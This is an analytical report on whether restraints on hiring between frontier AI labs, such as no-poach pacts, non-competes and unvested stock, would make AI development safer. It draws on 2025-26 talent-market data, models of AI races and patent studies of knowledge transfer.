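# Whether restraining competition for AI talent would make AI development safer

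## How AI labs compete for researchers, and what restraint could mean

Frontier labs are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of the day. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Few people have ever trained such a model, and the labs hire many of them from one another, sometimes offering nine-figure pay packages. A hiring restraint is any arrangement that makes it harder, slower or less rewarding for a researcher to move between AI developers. Employers normally want restraints to protect their business. This report examines whether restraints would also make AI development safer.

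The safety case for restraint rests on two claims. The first is that researchers who change labs take methods with them, including tacit knowledge (know-how that people pass on by working together and that documents do not fully capture), so free movement may spread dangerous techniques. The second is that bidding for researchers may add to race pressure, the incentive to develop faster or less carefully because a rival may arrive first. Restraint also has several drawbacks. A researcher who cannot join one lab may join another that tests less. Staff who cannot easily quit have less influence over their employer, today's leading labs may become harder to challenge, and researchers lose pay and freedom.

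### The market in 2025 and 2026

Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information it compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The true number is probably higher, because the count leaves out managers, executives and interns, and public information misses some people. Far fewer people get the famous offers.

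Headcount in these jobs has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, both from small bases, compared with 27% at Google DeepMind. DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. This ratio falls when a company hires less as well as when more people leave, so on its own it is a poor measure of loyalty.

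SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a database of some 650 million professionals, published retention figures for AI labs in its yearly report on technology hiring. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) explains the measure as the share of people hired at least two years earlier who were still at the lab at the end of their second year. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If departures come at an even rate, roughly 11% of staff leave Anthropic each year and 18% leave OpenAI. (The Anthropic cohort was small, since the whole company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024.) So most people at these labs stay in any given year, and OpenAI's rate is close to that of a large technology company. The moves are unusual in how senior some of the people are, how quickly they leave and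 what they get for moving.

Lilian Weng, for example, joined OpenAI around 2018, rose to vice-president for research and safety, and left in 2024. She then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. On 27 July 2026 she told colleagues that her health could not bear the strain of startup life. Within a day or two OpenAI confirmed that she would return to lead a team whose work includes recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to improve later methods and models. Huxiu's Chinese account, *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026), and Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026) give the same sequence of events. After she left, two of Thinking Machines' six original co-founders remained, and 13 of its 42 founding staff had gone.

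A month earlier, Google had lost two people within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him, Nolan reported. People often move in groups like this, which matters if know-how is held by teams.

Academic work on these flows lags behind the market. The fullest study here, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), uses job titles and descriptions to identify AI positions, then counts a flow whenever someone's next job is at a different parent company. A firm's place in the resulting network helped predict its later market value, even after accounting for the size of its AI workforce. This is consistent with firms gaining from their connections to other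 firms' talent, though a valuable firm may simply attract better-connected people. The data stop in 2022, before most of the events above.

### What the labs offer

Meta drove up pay for AI researchers in the summer of 2025. MacLellan (2025) wrote in *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?* that multiple sources had confirmed signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly pay packages at least that large. Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, $1.5 billion over at least six years, a figure Meta disputes. Tulloch declined but joined Meta late that year, according to *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026). By January 2026, their sources were describing eight-figure offers at companies that build products on other firms' models.

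Those are the extremes. Base salaries for staff software engineers at Anthropic run from $350,000 to $850,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, which relays reporting by Fortune. Equity can be worth far more than salary. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026, it disclosed that holders of its stock options had paper gains of $119 billion as of 30 September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Divided evenly among its 5,300 employees, that would be about $22 million each, but the gains are surely spread very unevenly, and former staff hold some of the options.

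Equity also discourages people from leaving. About $73 billion of those gains had vested, meaning that the holders had served long enough to exercise the options. The other $46 billion had not, and an employee who quits normally forfeits whatever has not vested. Anthropic's newer stock awards mostly vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Andrew Benson, whose company Hill runs a market in private shares, told CNN that Anthropic had very few departures because people knew what leaving would cost them, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. Unvested stock is therefore a hiring restraint by the definition above, because it makes leaving expensive and a rival who wants the person has to make up the loss.

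Researchers choose employers for reasons besides money. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists access to computing power, influence over what the company builds, and freedom to pursue a preferred technical approach. DeepMind's recent trouble is partly about that freedom. The company tightened its review of publications, with a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, and steered researchers toward Gemini. Current and former staff told Nolan that morale had sunk, but they also mentioned cash-heavy offers and the appeal of rivals' stock, so it is hard to say how much the loss of freedom did by itself. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, found that some of the people who turned down offers like Meta's were betting on their own startup's shares, while others believed in its mission.

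### Why California matters

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are based a short drive south. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. The law therefore voids non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from working for a rival for a set time. An engineer can resign from one lab on Friday and start at another on Monday, provided she takes no secrets with her.

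Employers outside California can often use non-competes more freely. Fortune (2025) reported that companies were using strict non-competes as well as high pay to keep AI researchers, and Google DeepMind has its head office in London, where California's rule against non-competes does not apply. A policy based on non-competes would not work for the labs in San Francisco unless California changed its law or Congress overrode it.

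### Kinds of restraint

Restraints differ in who imposes them and whom they bind.

- A no-poach agreement is a pact between employers not to recruit or hire each other's staff. It binds the companies, and a researcher who never signed it may not even know that it exists.
- A restrictive clause in an employment contract binds the researcher, either through a non-compete or through garden leave. Garden leave is a period after resignation in which the employee draws pay but may not work, for the old employer or a new one.
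- A court order binds whomever the judge names, usually the researcher, the new employer or both. The typical ground is a trade secret, valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that the law protects against wrongful taking or use.
- A state limit on movement is a rule by which a government forbids certain moves or requires permission for them, for instance a move to a foreign developer. It binds everyone within its terms, whatever their contracts provide.
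- Public hiring means that a government or national laboratory recruits researchers away from the companies. It binds nobody, and it restrains the market only by giving researchers a better reason to leave it or stay out of it.

These measures would affect researchers very differently. Three months of paid garden leave would have delayed Weng's start at OpenAI until late October. A no-poach agreement between the two companies could have prevented her from joining at all, without compensation. A no-poach agreement also tends to lower pay by reducing the number of employers bidding for researchers, while a public employer tends to raise it by adding another bidder.

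Some conduct that looks like restraint falls outside the list. MacLellan reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have each said they will not match poaching offers. This is a pay policy if each decides it alone, but if they agreed on it, it would be a pact between employers about wages, which is closely related to a no-poach agreement.

### Three meanings of "safer"

Calling a restraint "safer" could be a claim about how fast the frontier advances, how many developers are near it, or how careful each developer is. A single restraint can improve one of these and worsen another.

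Restraining competition for researchers could either slow or speed up improvement in the most capable models. If labs learn a lot from the people they hire away from each other, fewer moves should slow them all down. But departures also interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who remain, as Axios points out. A lab that keeps its teams intact might therefore get more done.

It is just as hard to tell whether restraint would raise or lower the number of developers. With fewer labs near the frontier, there are fewer places where a dangerous model could be built or stolen, and an agreement to slow down needs fewer parties. Some 20 employees followed Murati from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, and OpenAI and Meta later hired away several of her co-founders. Restraint might have kept the company from getting started if it had been imposed in 2024, or helped it stay strong if imposed in 2026.

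Care covers testing, security, safeguards and readiness to delay a release. Bidding for researchers may reduce that care by changing who joins a lab. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about recruits who come for the money and not the mission. Anthropic reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. The question is sensible, but candidates who want the job can guess the right answer.

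Free movement may also make labs more careful. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that outside criticism works partly because companies fear their staff will conclude that they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. Researchers have this influence, or exit leverage, because they could credibly leave, and a restraint that makes leaving harder reduces it.

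These quantities have no common unit. Suppose a restraint slowed the frontier by two months and led one large lab to halve its testing. Whether that is a gain depends on what the other labs do with the two months and how dangerous the undertested model is. Anyone who claims that restraint is "safer" has to give the expected effect on all three quantities.

### Compared with what?

A new restraint should be judged only by what it would change in the market as it stood in late 2026, which already had restraints. Unvested stock discourages people from leaving, some employers outside California use non-competes, and companies already go to court. Apple, which has lost more than 400 employees to OpenAI, is suing it over an alleged scheme to extract confidential information from job candidates. The effect of a new restraint would also depend on which labs it covered. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek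 compete with the American leaders on models but do not draw on the same pool of talent, according to Fortune (2026), so a pact among American labs would leave the Chinese labs' hiring largely as it is.

Investors, as well as people concerned with AI risk, have worried about competition for AI talent. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* observes that athletes often have long contracts, while AI employment agreements are "short-term and liquid", so a rival can poach anyone at any time. The article calls it ironic that the AI safety community popularised race dynamics as something to avoid, and that a race then developed, first over computing power and then over talent.

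The essay attributes the bidding for researchers to human nature and does not recommend longer contracts or any other restraint. A testable proposal would have to specify which developers it binds, which moves it exempts (such as a researcher quitting over a safety dispute), how long it holds researchers back, who pays in the meantime, and who enforces it against a lab that wants to hire them.

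## Whether bidding for researchers makes labs race harder

The argument that bidding for researchers adds to race pressure has four steps.

1. Labs hurry because arriving first pays.
2. When one lab hires another's researchers, it improves its own chance of arriving first and worsens the other lab's.
3. The lab that lost people therefore hurries more, or takes less care, to stay in contention.
4. A hiring restraint would remove that pressure.

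The evidence on these steps comes mostly from mathematical models of races, plus an experiment in which members of the public played a race game. None of this work includes hiring, so applying it to the market for researchers takes some inference.

### A race in which care costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with safety of 0.8 has a 20% chance of disaster.

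A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays out, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and that success is worth 1 − *e* to the runner-up, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Staying out is better as long as Δ is at least *es*. The leader can therefore choose safety up to Δ/*e* without provoking a challenge, or complete safety if the gap is larger than *e*.

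This supports the third step of the argument, but only for some hiring between labs. In an illustration with invented numbers, enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.4, so the leader chooses safety of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the runner-up hires some of the leader's staff and 0.1 of capability moves with them, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. But if the leader hires the same amount of capability from the runner-up, the gap grows to 0.6 and the leader can choose complete safety. A restraint that blocked both hires would prevent harm in the first case and cause it in the second. OpenAI's hiring of Lilian Weng from Thinking Machines, a much smaller company, looks more like a leader hiring from a challenger than the reverse.

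The number of teams matters because the top two are likely to be closer in capability when there are more teams. With enmity at 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the formula from Armstrong and colleagues gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. They also found that knowing capabilities can increase the danger, since the chance of disaster with two teams falls to 50% if neither team knows its own capability or the other's.

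The model is deliberately simple. Each team chooses once, only the winner's safety matters, and a team can go faster only by cutting precautions. Real labs can also go faster by spending more on computing power, and they can change their minds when they see what a rival does.

### Three reasons to hurry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how fast labs would choose to go during the "takeoff period," which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, and that share stays fixed throughout the period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. Going faster leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys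 the future profits of all three.

Gan measures a lab's incentive to hurry by how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before the lab will accept it. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by about 0.083, which Gan expresses as 8.3% a month. This threshold has three parts.

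- Discounting contributes 0.25 points. Labs prefer to have their profits sooner, at a rate of 3% a year.
- Shared hazard contributes 0.5 points. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds to the industry, so it wants three times as much safety in return for waiting.
- The contest for a commercial prize contributes 7.5 points. Every month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning at its rivals' expense.

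With *N* labs, the threshold is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month. At that value, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level.

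If one rule set the same research share for every lab, the labs together would bear all of the hazard, and one of them would win the prize however fast they went. Their only reason to hurry would be discounting. They would accept a month of delay if it removed 0.25%, about a thirty-third of what a racing lab would require. The table gives Gan's results for these two cases and several variations.

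| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but a head start does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
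| Three labs, contest twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan stresses that the calibration is illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The contest's 7.5 points are therefore the remainder that discounting and shared hazard could not explain. If real labs hurry for another reason, such as their founders' ambitions, this method would still attribute their hurry to the prize. The figures therefore show how a prize could drive a race, but they are not evidence that a prize drives the current race.

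The contest also matters more when the race is more dangerous. When labs race at 75% risk, removing the contest but keeping the shared hazard closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. At 25% risk, it closes only 69%. If Gan fixes the shared-hazard problem first, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap at 75% risk and 20% at 25% risk. The two forces amplify each other because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates finds every gain from speed more attractive.

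### How hiring could enter the model

Labs in Gan's model go faster by using more compute, and labour is not an input. A hiring restraint would therefore have to work by changing something the labs take as given, such as how productive their research is, how long a lead lasts or how many labs there are. Gan does not discuss hiring, so what follows is inference from the model.

A restraint could make research less productive, by slowing the spread of methods, or more productive, by keeping teams together. Gan's checks with slower and faster technology suggest how labs might react. When the takeoff period lasts 24 months at full speed instead of 18, racing labs cut their research share from 50% to 37%, and the probability of catastrophe is 70%. When it lasts 12 months, they raise the share to 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability is 79%. So labs' own choices add to whatever the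 restraint did to productivity. (These checks assume that full speed carries a 75% risk however long it takes, so they leave out much of the direct benefit of having more months for safety research.)

The probability of catastrophe in the model depends heavily on how much a head start is worth. Making the contest half as decisive lowers that probability from 75% to 49%, a bigger improvement than going from three labs to two. A restraint on hiring might have that effect, and would help a lot if it did. A lab that pulls ahead can turn a small lead into a large one by attracting its rivals' best people with more valuable stock and more interesting work. Staff at Google DeepMind mentioned rivals' stock as one reason for departures there. Blocking such moves would remove one advantage of being ahead. But it would also make a lead more valuable by stopping the laggards from hiring people who know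 how the leader did it.

The number of labs could change too, because people who leave one lab sometimes start another. In Gan's results, two labs race far less than three, and four race as hard as the model allows. This is partly because Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. Gan also tested a version in which each lab has its own fixed hazard. Labs may then put less into research as their number grows, but total risk still rose with each added lab, from one to five.

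Researchers who change labs take safety methods with them as well as dangerous ones. If researchers moved less often and this slowed the growth of safety knowledge by a quarter, racing labs in Gan's model would put 95% of their compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would reach 89%. If safety knowledge grew a quarter faster, the probability would be 66%. The labs respond to safer technology by racing faster, which cancels about a quarter of the gain.

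All of this assumes that losing some researchers matters to a lab that keeps its compute. It probably does today, judging by what labs pay to get them. It is less clear whether it will in the takeoff period, when AI by definition does the engineering. Human researchers could matter less then, or the few whose judgment still counts could matter more because each would direct much more AI labour.

### If labs shared everything

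Gan's result on open publication poses a problem for the case for restraint. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier, and research at any one lab would advance them all equally. No lab could improve its odds of winning by hurrying, so there would be no race.

The shared-hazard problem would also disappear. When each lab has its own frontier, it gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the hazard. If all the labs share one frontier, each lab's research changes the arrival date and the hazard in the same proportion, so the lab gives them the same relative weight as a common rule would. The labs therefore slow to the common rule's pace without being ordered to.

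When researchers leave the leading lab for its rivals, the rivals gradually learn some of what it knows. A leader that expects rivals to learn its methods within a few months has less reason to rush to develop them. A restraint on hiring that kept rivals from catching up would make a lead last longer and be worth more, so it could add to the race pressure it was meant to reduce.

The comparison has limits, because a lab that publishes a finding still has it, while a lab that loses a researcher has to replace her. Publication also reaches every rival at once, whereas a hire helps only one, which can use what it learns to get ahead of the others. Gan notes that keeping some research private, or even delaying publication, would bring back part of the contest. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

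Armstrong and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite, since in their model the danger is greatest when the top two teams are level. But Gan's model has a similar property. The formula in Gan's appendix implies that, in the baseline case and with the benefit of a head start held fixed, the contest pushes labs hardest when all three are level. So free movement has two opposing effects. It keeps labs close together, which makes a small burst of speed more likely to decide the winner, but it also shortens any lead, which reduces what the winner gets.

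Whether bidding for researchers makes labs race harder probably depends on how fast methods spread compared with how long a lab must hold a lead to benefit from it. A lab has little reason to hurry if rivals will catch up within weeks, but if catching up takes them a year, it can collect most of the reward while they are still close behind. Restraining bidding looks best in the second case, and worst where it slows a spread of methods that would otherwise make leads nearly worthless.

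### How people behaved in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play a race for money, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

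The risk from Unsafe moves grew with the share of rounds in which a player chose them. A winner who chose Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The results did not support the predictions the researchers registered in advance. They expected a maximum risk of 90% to make people more careful than one of 60%, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. The share was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices either. The findings about rivals and falling behind come from further analysis of the same data, so they are best taken as hypotheses to test in another experiment.

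In that analysis, the rival's choice in the previous round was the strongest predictor of what a participant would do. If the rival had played Unsafe, the odds that the participant would play Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on what else the researchers controlled for. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that raises the probability of playing Unsafe from 50% to about 65% to 70%. However, some pairs may be more reckless than others. The statistical model the researchers had planned in advance allows for this, and it gives a smaller estimate of about 1.3 times the odds (p = 0.057).

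The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe next (p = 0.048), but the p-value rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out what participants did in the first round. When the participant had just played Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction. In a simpler analysis that ignores how position interacts with recent moves, participants who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

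A lab that has just lost a team to a rival is further behind, but it has not necessarily seen the rival do anything dangerous. The game therefore only weakly supports the idea that the lab would respond by taking less care. It somewhat more strongly supports the worry that labs copy each other's visible recklessness, which a restraint on hiring would do little to address directly. Managers might treat a raid as aggression and respond in kind, but the game had no move like that.

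Players' positions also resulted from their own earlier choices, so people who were behind had often been more cautious to begin with. An experiment could test the effect of a raid by taking steps from a randomly chosen player, giving them to the other, and seeing whether the player who lost them becomes less careful. Researchers could also check labs' own records to see whether labs shorten testing or bring releases forward in the months after a team leaves.

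### When labs can watch each other

Models in which labs choose once cannot show whether they would hold back in the hope that others will too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and can see each other's progress. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

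If the risk to the firms themselves is low enough, they cannot sustain a steady pace at the threshold, because each would gain by racing to arrive first. If the risk is high enough, the steady pace is stable and permanent racing is not. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do, even though both would earn more at the steady pace.

The model also gives reason to doubt that losing staff to a rival increases the danger. When the firms are pacing themselves and one falls behind, it goes as fast as it can until it catches up. But the risk of disaster depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone, so the other firm's extra speed adds no danger while it is still behind. If the leader is close enough to the threshold, it may even find it worthwhile to wait. When both firms are already going at full speed, the one that loses people cannot speed up.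 In practice it could still cut its precautions, but the model does not include that option.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys an AI system, after a fixed delay. The delay matters at intermediate levels of risk, where the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. A longer delay lets a firm that abandons the safe pace build a bigger lead before the other one notices.

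Researchers who change jobs may shorten that delay. Even someone who reveals no trade secrets brings a sense of how far along her old employer is and how worried its rivals should be. If so, a hiring restraint could make it harder for labs to trust each other to slow down, unless outside evaluators or public reporting provided the same information. This conclusion seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of capabilities can raise the danger. But the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to what they learn, while Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond by speeding up or holding back. Real labs make these choices repeatedly, so the second model is the better guide on this point.

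### Pressure from other sources

Even an effective hiring restraint would leave labs free to choose how fast to develop AI. Gan makes this point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model each lab gains as much from hurrying as it did before. A hiring pact would also leave that gain unchanged unless it affected what a lead is worth, how productive research is or how many labs compete.

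Restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. If one of Gan's three labs cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would slow only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that the same limit would bring if it bound all three. Those figures are for limits on research speed, but a lab that was alone in giving up hiring from its rivals would have a similar problem, because they could go on hiring from it and from each other. A pact would avoid that only if every major lab joined and kept to it.

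Labs would also still compete for customers, investors and computing power, and governments have their own reasons to hurry them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that belief in a race between the United States and China could weaken safety practices. An agreement among American labs about whom they hire would not change that belief.

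## Whether fewer moves would slow the spread of dangerous methods

Hiring restraints might also make AI safer by slowing diffusion, the spread of methods and know-how from the developer that found them to others. The size of the effect depends on how much know-how a recruit brings and how easily the same methods could spread in other ways.

### What a researcher takes along

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab knows specific results, such as which mixture of training data worked best, and these can be easy to pass on. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that someone could relay many of the labs' key algorithmic secrets in a short conversation.

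A researcher who changes labs also knows which ideas failed. A lab may spend months and a lot of computing power on an idea before dropping it, and it has little reason to tell anyone. A rival that hires someone who saw the idea fail can skip the experiment.

Researchers also have tacit skills, such as sensing early that a training run is going wrong or knowing which small experiments predict what a large model will do.

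Restricting job moves does little to stop the spread of a result that can be explained in one conversation, because a researcher can have that conversation without changing jobs. It does more to slow the spread of tacit skill, which takes months of working together to pass on.

### Evidence that hiring transfers know-how

Most of the evidence comes from patents in older industries, especially semiconductors. A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, so economists can follow an engineer to a new firm and see whose inventions she builds on there.

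*Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) traced citations to important semiconductor inventions. Knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and engineers in those regions often moved between local firms. This fits the idea that engineers carry knowledge when they change jobs. But firms in such regions may also share suppliers and universities, and a comparison between regions cannot easily separate the effects of those ties from the effects of job changes.

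Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, identified 28 semiconductor engineers who had patented in the United States and later did so in Korea or Taiwan. The engineers' 82 later patents contained 572 citations. The researchers matched each cited patent with an uncited one of the same type and age, and found that the cited patents belonged to the engineer's old employer significantly more often.

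The same work describes why Samsung wanted engineers as well as designs. Samsung entered the memory chip business in 1983 and licensed designs from Micron, a struggling American startup that was reluctant to reveal know-how Samsung could build on. Samsung also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and hired engineers from IBM, Intel and other firms there. Ten months after developing a 64K chip from Micron's design, the laboratory had its own design for a 256K chip, reportedly better than Micron's. Korean companies sometimes paid such recruits three or four times what they paid their own chief executives. Samsung was also spending heavily on its own research, so the recruits were only partly responsible for its progress.

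An engineer who changes firms will naturally keep citing her own earlier patents, so a rise in her new firm's citations to them does not show that her colleagues learned anything. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) compared how often a firm cited a recruit's earlier patents before and after hiring her, relative to similar patents by other inventors. Firms already cited future recruits' patents unusually often before hiring them, so a simple comparison after the move would exaggerate the effect. Hiring roughly tripled the firm's citations to her earlier patents, from a very low base. Almost half of the increase came from the recruit herself, and only about a third came from people who had not collaborated with her. Her share of the increase persisted over time.

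An inventor who changes firms often continues her old line of work, and the rest of the new firm may learn little from her. Blocking her move would keep that work from the new firm. When a group moves together, as when two AlphaFold colleagues followed John Jumper to Anthropic, more of their shared know-how may come with them.

How much spreads this way also depends on how often people move. Average yearly turnover at Silicon Valley electronics firms was above 35% in the 1970s, according to a history quoted by Singh and Agrawal. That is about twice OpenAI's recent rate and three times Anthropic's, as estimated from SignalFire's retention figures.

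How much knowledge a move spreads also depends on who hires whom. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003), a companion study of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones, found that knowledge was more likely to transfer when the hiring firm was less tied to its own past research, when the engineer's expertise was far from the firm's, and when she worked outside its core technologies. Frontier labs that hire from each other mostly put people with familiar expertise to work on their main models. If the pattern holds in AI, a pact among the leading labs would block the moves that transfer the least knowledge while still allowing moves to newcomers and to companies entering the field, which transfer more.

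Evidence from AI itself is less direct. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* uses a database of about 535 million job records to map AI workers' moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. The researchers scored each firm by how many people it hired from other well-connected firms. Other things being equal, a firm whose score rose by one standard deviation was worth about 2.3% more the following year. Firms that rose sharply in the ranking were later worth about 10% more than similar firms that did not.

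The link with earnings was weaker, and the researchers acknowledge that financial results do not directly measure knowledge transfer. The data also exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded. The semiconductor studies are therefore better evidence that hiring transfers know-how, even though they concern another industry and an earlier period.

### What non-compete laws do to innovation

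American states differ in how easily employers can enforce non-compete clauses, and courts sometimes change the rules. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, used a yearly score of each state's rules from 1991 to 2014. The scores changed 73 times. About 90% of these changes came from court decisions, so they probably had little to do with local economic trends. The researchers compared patents in states that changed their rules with patents in states that didn't, for up to ten years after each state's first change.

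An average-sized tightening reduced patenting by 16% to 18%, with each patent weighted by how often later patents cited it. The effect grew over the decade. Estimates varied by state, with 10 of the 15 showing a fall. Firms did not seem to be simply keeping more inventions secret, since patenting also fell in pharmaceuticals and medical devices, where firms patent almost everything.

Defenders of non-competes argue that firms invest more when staff cannot take ideas to a competitor. Johnson and colleagues found that firms did invest more in research and other intangible assets, but still produced fewer patents. Inventors changed jobs less, and patenting fell most in the technologies where moves fell most. Patents that drew on other American firms' work fell about twice as much as those that did not, which suggests that less know-how was passing between firms.

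In *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, Reinmuth and Rockall (2023) used a different record of legal changes and also found that innovation fell. In a later summary, they report that a typical tightening cut the share of inventors changing employers by 31% after five years and corporate patenting by about 14%. Patenting fell by 32% in younger fields, including much of software, and by 13% in older ones.

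Less innovation is usually a drawback, but someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may want it. If a restraint slowed AI research by 16%, a year's work would take a little over 14 months. Labs also make progress by buying more computing power, which *Situational Awareness* treats as about as important as better algorithms. If the 16% slowdown applied only to the half of progress that comes from algorithms, a year's progress would take about 13 months.

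Even that modest delay is uncertain. The fall in patenting built up over years, while frontier labs release new models every few months. The extra research spending also suggests that a leading lab might invest more in making discoveries if it expected to keep them to itself, so the frontier could advance faster while the rest of the field slowed. There is also little reason to think that the lost innovation would be the dangerous part. In the patent data, high-quality inventions fell at least as much as the rest, and a slowdown in AI research would presumably slow safety work as well.

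### Other ways out of a lab

A method can reach a rival even if nobody changes jobs.

- Publications describe methods outright, although labs can withhold or delay them. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, after years in which nearly everything came out.
- Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Outsiders can study and modify them, but the parameters do not fully reveal how the developer trained the model.
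- Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A rival needs access only to the finished product, and may copy an ability without learning the method behind it.
- Theft includes hacking and copying by insiders. *Situational Awareness* mentions the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking AI code from Google.
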